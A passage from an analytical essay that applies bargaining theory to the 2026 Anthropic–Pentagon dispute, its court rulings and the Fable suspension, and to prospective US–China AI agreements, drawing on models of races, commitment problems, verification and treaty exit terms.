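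The Pentagon's reason for carrying out the threat after it had failed is less obvious. The department says Claude had become a real security risk. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism. A third possibility is that the designation helped the Pentagon bargain with other AI companies by showing them what might happen if they refused. The employees' letter describes a fear of this kind, but it is not evidence of what Hegseth intended.

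### Whether a ZOPA existed

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote to Amodei on March 4, five days after Hegseth announced the designation: "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received formal notice of the designation later that day. On March 5, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that talks had resumed, while Michael posted that there was no active negotiation. Axios found that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed the two sides had been "within inches of a deal".

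The email is good evidence that the negotiators had nearly agreed on wording, but weaker evidence of a ZOPA, because Michael may have been encouraging one last concession and the final decision was not his. Hegseth's determination is dated March 3, so he had apparently signed it before Michael wrote. A source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios that his bottom line was "all lawful uses" and that there was nothing to discuss short of that. Amodei did not move either. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, describes his position in the released emails as consistent, with the same two uses excluded.

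If both men meant what they said, the ZOPA was empty, because Hegseth would refuse any contract with binding exceptions and Amodei would refuse any contract without them. Neither was holding out for money, so a higher price would not have helped.

But negotiators often overstate their limits, and there are reasons to think the exceptions would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. It had worked under them for more than a year. Amodei said he knew of no operation they had obstructed, and the Pentagon maintains that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal.

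The Pentagon seems to have valued the right to decide for itself how to use Claude. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that in December Michael asked Amodei a hypothetical question about using Claude to stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States, and that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, likewise argues for the America First Policy Institute that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on. On this view, a clause can harm the military even if it never blocks an operation.

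Anthropic replies that it reserved no such control. Once the military has deployed Claude on its classified systems, the company cannot see how anyone uses it, change it or switch it off. The exceptions were contractual promises that Anthropic could not enforce technically. This reply addresses the fear of sabotage better than it addresses the objection in principle, because a promise not to do something lawful still limits what a commander may order.

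OpenAI said that its agreement with the Pentagon kept the same two red lines as Anthropic's and added a third, against giving AI high-stakes decisions, according to Deseret News (2026). So a company and the Pentagon could agree on wording that the company could present as a set of limits and the Pentagon could accept as "all lawful uses". Axios doubted that the same wording would satisfy Anthropic. The remaining disagreement was probably about whether the limits would still apply to legal uses.

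Axios also described issues that could be added to the deal, such as a donation by Anthropic to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children, or its support for policies that both sides favoured. Extra issues can create a ZOPA, as in the software example, but only if each party is willing to accept something else in place of its position on the exceptions. No public evidence shows that either party was willing to do this.

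Michael and Amodei may well have been close to language that both could sign. There is much less reason to think Hegseth would have approved it. The public documents were also selected for a lawsuit. Anthropic used the March 4 email to argue that the Pentagon did not really consider the company a danger, while Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" in a memorandum supporting the designation. Neither document is a candid statement of the worst deal its side would accept.

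### The two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She wrote that neither the Constitution nor the law the government had invoked allowed "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique" of the administration's views, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), the order leaves the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier, but the Pentagon may not label Anthropic a supply-chain risk under the law at issue in her court or forbid contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

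In bargaining terms, Lin let the Pentagon take its own BATNA by dropping Anthropic as a supplier, but stopped it from worsening Anthropic's BATNA by punishing the company outside the transaction. Her reasons were that the government had retaliated against protected speech, had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond, and had applied a law aimed at sabotage too broadly. She did not set a general rule against hard bargaining, and her ruling does not protect Anthropic from the harm of losing the Pentagon as a customer.

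The D.C. Circuit took a different view of the second law. In April it had refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with military supply during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Constantin reports that Henderson read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, and its history as concerning hostile states rather than a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

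The majority in effect treated the exclusion as part of the Pentagon's own alternative. A department that has decided Claude is unsafe for its systems has a reason to stop its contractors from bringing it back in. That reason does not extend to a contractor's unrelated business, which is the part of the exclusion Lin struck down. The two decisions can therefore both stand, though they differ on the government's motives.

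| Government measure | Decision | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ending its own purchases of Claude | Both courts leave the Pentagon free to do this | Loses the Pentagon as a customer |
| Designation under the 2018 supply-chain act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | D.C. Circuit upheld it | Cannot supply the Pentagon directly or through contractors |
| Designation under a separate defence law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Lin struck it down | No further exclusion under this law |
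| Ban on contractors' commercial activity with Anthropic | Lin struck it down | Contractors may use Claude in other work |
| Other agencies' bans on Anthropic | Lin struck down several | Can sell to those agencies |

The government says it will appeal Lin's ruling, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by late November, when Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Anthropic says the surviving designation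 could also lead an inter-agency council to exclude the company from the whole federal government.

Going into December 2026, Anthropic can sell to almost everyone except the Pentagon, and the Pentagon needs Claude less than it did in February. Both sides have better alternatives to a deal than before, and so less reason to make one. Better models could change that. In March, Axios expected that Anthropic's next models would be so strong in cyber operations that military officials would press for access.

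### The dispute over Fable

A second conflict between Anthropic and the government ended in an agreement. In June 2026 the government ordered the company to suspend two models, Fable and Mythos, and developers in India lost access overnight, Constantin reports. The shutdown was tied to security concerns. According to TechSpot, the agreement, reached the same month, allowed Anthropic to release the models but left the lawsuit over the blacklist unresolved. By late August federal agencies were using both models.

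Anthropic's alternatives were much worse this time. When it refused the Pentagon's terms, it could still sell Claude to other customers. A suspension left it with no outside customers for the two models, so it could only sell older models, go to court or wait, and it lost sales each week it waited. The government's alternative to a deal was to leave the order in place, which it could do without first finding another supplier.

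Bargaining theory predicts that a party in Anthropic's position will concede more and settle sooner, and the quick agreement is consistent with that. But the two disputes were also about different things. A company can often meet a security concern by degrees, with more testing or tighter safeguards, whereas the Pentagon talks stalled over who had the final say on lawful uses. Either difference could explain why only one dispute ended in a deal, and two cases involving the same company are too few to tell which mattered more.

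## AI agreements between states: bargaining models and the US–China talks

Unlike Anthropic and the Pentagon, the United States and China have no court that can limit what each does to the other. An AI agreement between the two countries will therefore last only as long as both prefer it to their alternatives.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why there should almost always be a bargaining range, or ZOPA, between two states. Suppose two states can either divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything, so it is worth $30 to each. Both states prefer any split that gives each more than $30 to war. In general, if A would win with probability p and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize, both prefer a deal when A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B, a range as wide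 as the two costs combined.

This result depends on three assumptions: the states recognise that there is one true probability of victory, neither likes gambling for high stakes, and they can divide the prize. If all three hold, Fearon finds two explanations for war that work. One is that states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer today fails because one of them will later have the power and motive to break it.

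### An AI race in numbers

The same reasoning applies to a race for powerful AI. In this invented example, states A and B compete for a prize worth 1. With probability 0.1, the race ends in a catastrophe that destroys the prize and costs each state 1. Otherwise, A wins with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Racing is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.53 to A and 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.17 to B. If an agreement would prevent the race and the catastrophe, any split that gives A between 0.53 and 0.83 of the prize leaves both states at least as well off as racing.

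| Situation | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Width of the ZOPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning is 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| A's chance of winning is 0.9 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.29 |
| A's chance is 0.7, but the risk of catastrophe is 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| A puts its own chance at 0.85, and B puts its own at 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.65 | None |
| The same optimism, with a risk of catastrophe of 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

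A larger lead moves the range in A's favour but hardly changes its width, so it should bring A better terms without making an agreement much more likely. A greater risk of catastrophe widens the range if both sides believe in the risk. Mutual optimism can close the range, as in the fourth row, where the two states' estimates of their own chances add up to 1.35.

Both states have to believe in the risk for it to have its full effect on the bargain. Suppose A puts the risk at 0.2 and B thinks there is none. A would accept as little as 0.36, and B would give A at most 0.70. If they split the surplus evenly, A gets 0.53, compared with 0.66 if B were equally worried. A government therefore does best if it convinces its rival of the danger while appearing unworried itself. This is the kind of motive to misrepresent that Fearon describes, and it makes official statements about AI risk hard to interpret.

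It is also unclear whether states could divide control over a dominant AI system. Fearon expects that side payments or links to other issues can usually make a dispute divisible. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible issues are really commitment problems. Two states could avoid the catastrophe by drawing lots for the system, with each state's chance matching its chance of winning the race, but the loser would have little reason to honour the result.

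States could also share the prize by building one AI system that serves them both. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives how such a system must behave if no other policy could make one party better off without hurting the other. A system that served only one party would also meet this condition, so a deal requires what Critch calls "BATNA dominance", which means that each party expects more from the shared system than from its BATNA. A party has a reason to exaggerate its BATNA to get more influence over the system. Commitment may also be a problem, because a system that meets the first condition gradually gives more weight to the party whose beliefs predict events better, and the other party may later regret joining.

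### Commitment problems and restraint

A shift in power can ruin a deal. Suppose A and B have equal chances of winning the race today, but A's chance will rise to 0.9 next year. Racing now is worth 0.35 to each, and an even split would give both 0.50. Next year A will accept nothing below 0.71, which leaves B at most 0.29. A can promise to keep the even split, but it will have a reason to break that promise. B therefore does better by racing now, although both would prefer the even split if it could last. A could solve the problem by immediately giving B something worth at least 0.06 that A could not take back.

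*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) analyses an extreme case in which the United States may be about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. In the paper's game, the US government is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The government sends a signal of restraint, and the rival either starts a preventive war or waits. If the rival waits, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. War would hurt both sides, but the rival would suffer more if it waited and the United States used its advantage.

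Spending money to show peaceful intentions achieves nothing in this game, because an aggressive government would also spend it to avoid war and preserve its chance to dominate. A penalty that applies only if the United States uses its advantage can work, provided the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from using that advantage.

That gain might be enormous, and a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation might care little about the usual penalty, a damaged reputation. Patell and Guest suggest larger penalties, such as keeping many American AI chips in a country that could seize them if the United States broke its word. They regard this as speculative, partly because a dominant United States might take the chips back by force. Intentions can also change, so even if today's government is restrained, its successor may not be.

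The rival may not need complete reassurance, though. Suppose a preventive war would do it 4 units of harm and American domination would do it 10, both invented figures. It should wait as long as it puts the chance of domination below 40%. If it sees a 50% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use that advantage to dominate it, the chance of domination is 30%, so it waits. Patell and Guest likewise conclude that restraint is hard to make credible when the rival is certain of American dominance, and more feasible when the rival has realistic doubts.

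### Verification and exit terms

Verification addresses a different fear, that the other side will cheat during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause in which a leading country and a follower six months behind stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The supply of computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the later a secret programme starts, the faster it progresses. A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it began after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

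Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual compliance, 3.2 from cheating undetected, 1.0 from a race and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it resumes development and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being better than complying once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, keeping the chance that high requires more intensive monitoring.

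The race serves as each country's BATNA, though Gan does not use the term. Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 by agreeing rather than racing, so it will spend no more than that on monitoring. In the main example, the cost of monitoring reaches this limit after 18.9 months. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

| Assumption in Gan's model | Last month in which the pause can hold |
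|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

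Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The shrinking time to respond is a more reliable result, because it appears in every version of the model that allows any time at all. Even so, the result depends on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses the best human experts. If only that final milestone mattered, such cheating would fail. Monitoring in the model also requires only money and equipment, whereas real inspections might expose military secrets.

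Fear of catastrophe widens the ZOPA, but it can also make an agreement harder to sustain by weakening the threat to resume the race if the other side cheats. When Gan used the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the leader initially preferred to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating. The threat became credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pause could hold only from then until month 10.4.

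In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how such an agreement should end, by surveying treaties and options rather than building a formal model. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries limit the computing power used to train AI, that they cannot switch off each other's systems, and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke examined sets out conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Most of their exit terms deal with a dissatisfied member that wants to leave.

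Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because a country outside the agreement might build one to catch up.

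An exit clause keeps each member's BATNA available, which makes joining safer but gives the other members less assurance. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other members do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal. Finke would drop the clause if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI. The five-year term is far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, but the two are not directly comparable because a limit on training slows progress rather than freezing it.

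### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The actual talks have been far more modest. At the first official US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, China sought relief from American controls on chip exports, and the two governments announced no agreement.

President Trump's May 2026 summit in Beijing produced few major new deals and left strategic competition unchanged, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, writing that the meeting had helped put AI issues into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

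When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the US and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing AI (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

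That summit took place in Shenzhen on November 19. The news aggregator BigGo Finance reported that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But EconoTimes reported that Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi called for coordination on safety (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

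BigGo Finance reported that the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described export controls as unresolved. The leaders discussed tariff cuts worth about $60 billion and Chinese purchases of American farm products. Concessions on such issues could in principle help the two sides reach an AI agreement, much as technical support made the software sale possible in the earlier example.

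These agreements show that a ZOPA exists for measures that require little of either country. A channel for reporting incidents can be useful to both countries whichever is ahead, and neither gains much by abandoning it, although either could still hide an embarrassing incident. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions could become a greater disadvantage if machines prove faster in combat, and compliance would be hard to check. None of the reported terms requires either country to give up chips, limit training or admit inspectors, so they provide little evidence about whether both would accept a pause like Gan's.

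### Whether the American lead helps

Bessent has said that China is willing to talk because the United States leads in AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said before the Washington summit that the United States had asked for talks because it feared losing its advantage. Each side thus claimed that the other had the weaker BATNA. Both have a motive to say so whether or not it is true, so these statements are poor evidence of who needed the talks more.

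The race example supports part of Bessent's argument. When A's chance of winning rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the value to B of racing falls from 0.17 to slightly below zero, so B should accept terms it would previously have refused. But A also demands more, so the ZOPA is no wider than before. A lead can therefore better explain why the weaker side would make concessions than why the two sides would agree at all.

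Export controls are meant to preserve that lead, and they could also make an agreement easier to enforce. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of China's, close to the six-month gap in Gan's model. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and the pause could not begin at the assumed monitoring cost. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for hardware controls, adds 1.3 months to the catch-up time. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader's work adds 2.9 months, so protecting research secrets may help more than restricting chips.

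Critics reply that the controls reduce their own effectiveness over time. Asia Times describes a consensus in China that further restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. In the race example, suppose the controls keep A's chance at 0.9 today but lead B to develop its own chips, so A's chance falls to 0.7 in five years. The least A would accept then falls from 0.71 to 0.53. A should therefore want a long-term deal now, while B has a reason to wait or to sign something it can renegotiate later. The strength of this objection depends on how quickly China can replace American chips, which we cannot learn from the bargaining models.

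A large lead can also make the weaker side less willing to trust a deal. Patell and Guest explain that the more dominant a country expects to become, the less its present promises are worth. A lead has mixed effects even in Gan's model. If the leader would win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, and the last month in which the pause can hold falls from 18.9 to 10.8. Relaxing chip controls could make a deal credible by giving China an immediate benefit, since the United States could not easily recover chips it had delivered. But the same chips would help China catch up and shorten the time available to respond to cheating.

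The 2026 talks don't show which side of this dispute is right. China kept talking while the United States led and tightened its controls, as Bessent's argument implies, but both governments would probably have wanted an incident channel anyway. A better test would be whether China accepts a concession it would rather not make, such as inspections of its data centres, and whether it does so under tighter controls or in return for looser ones.
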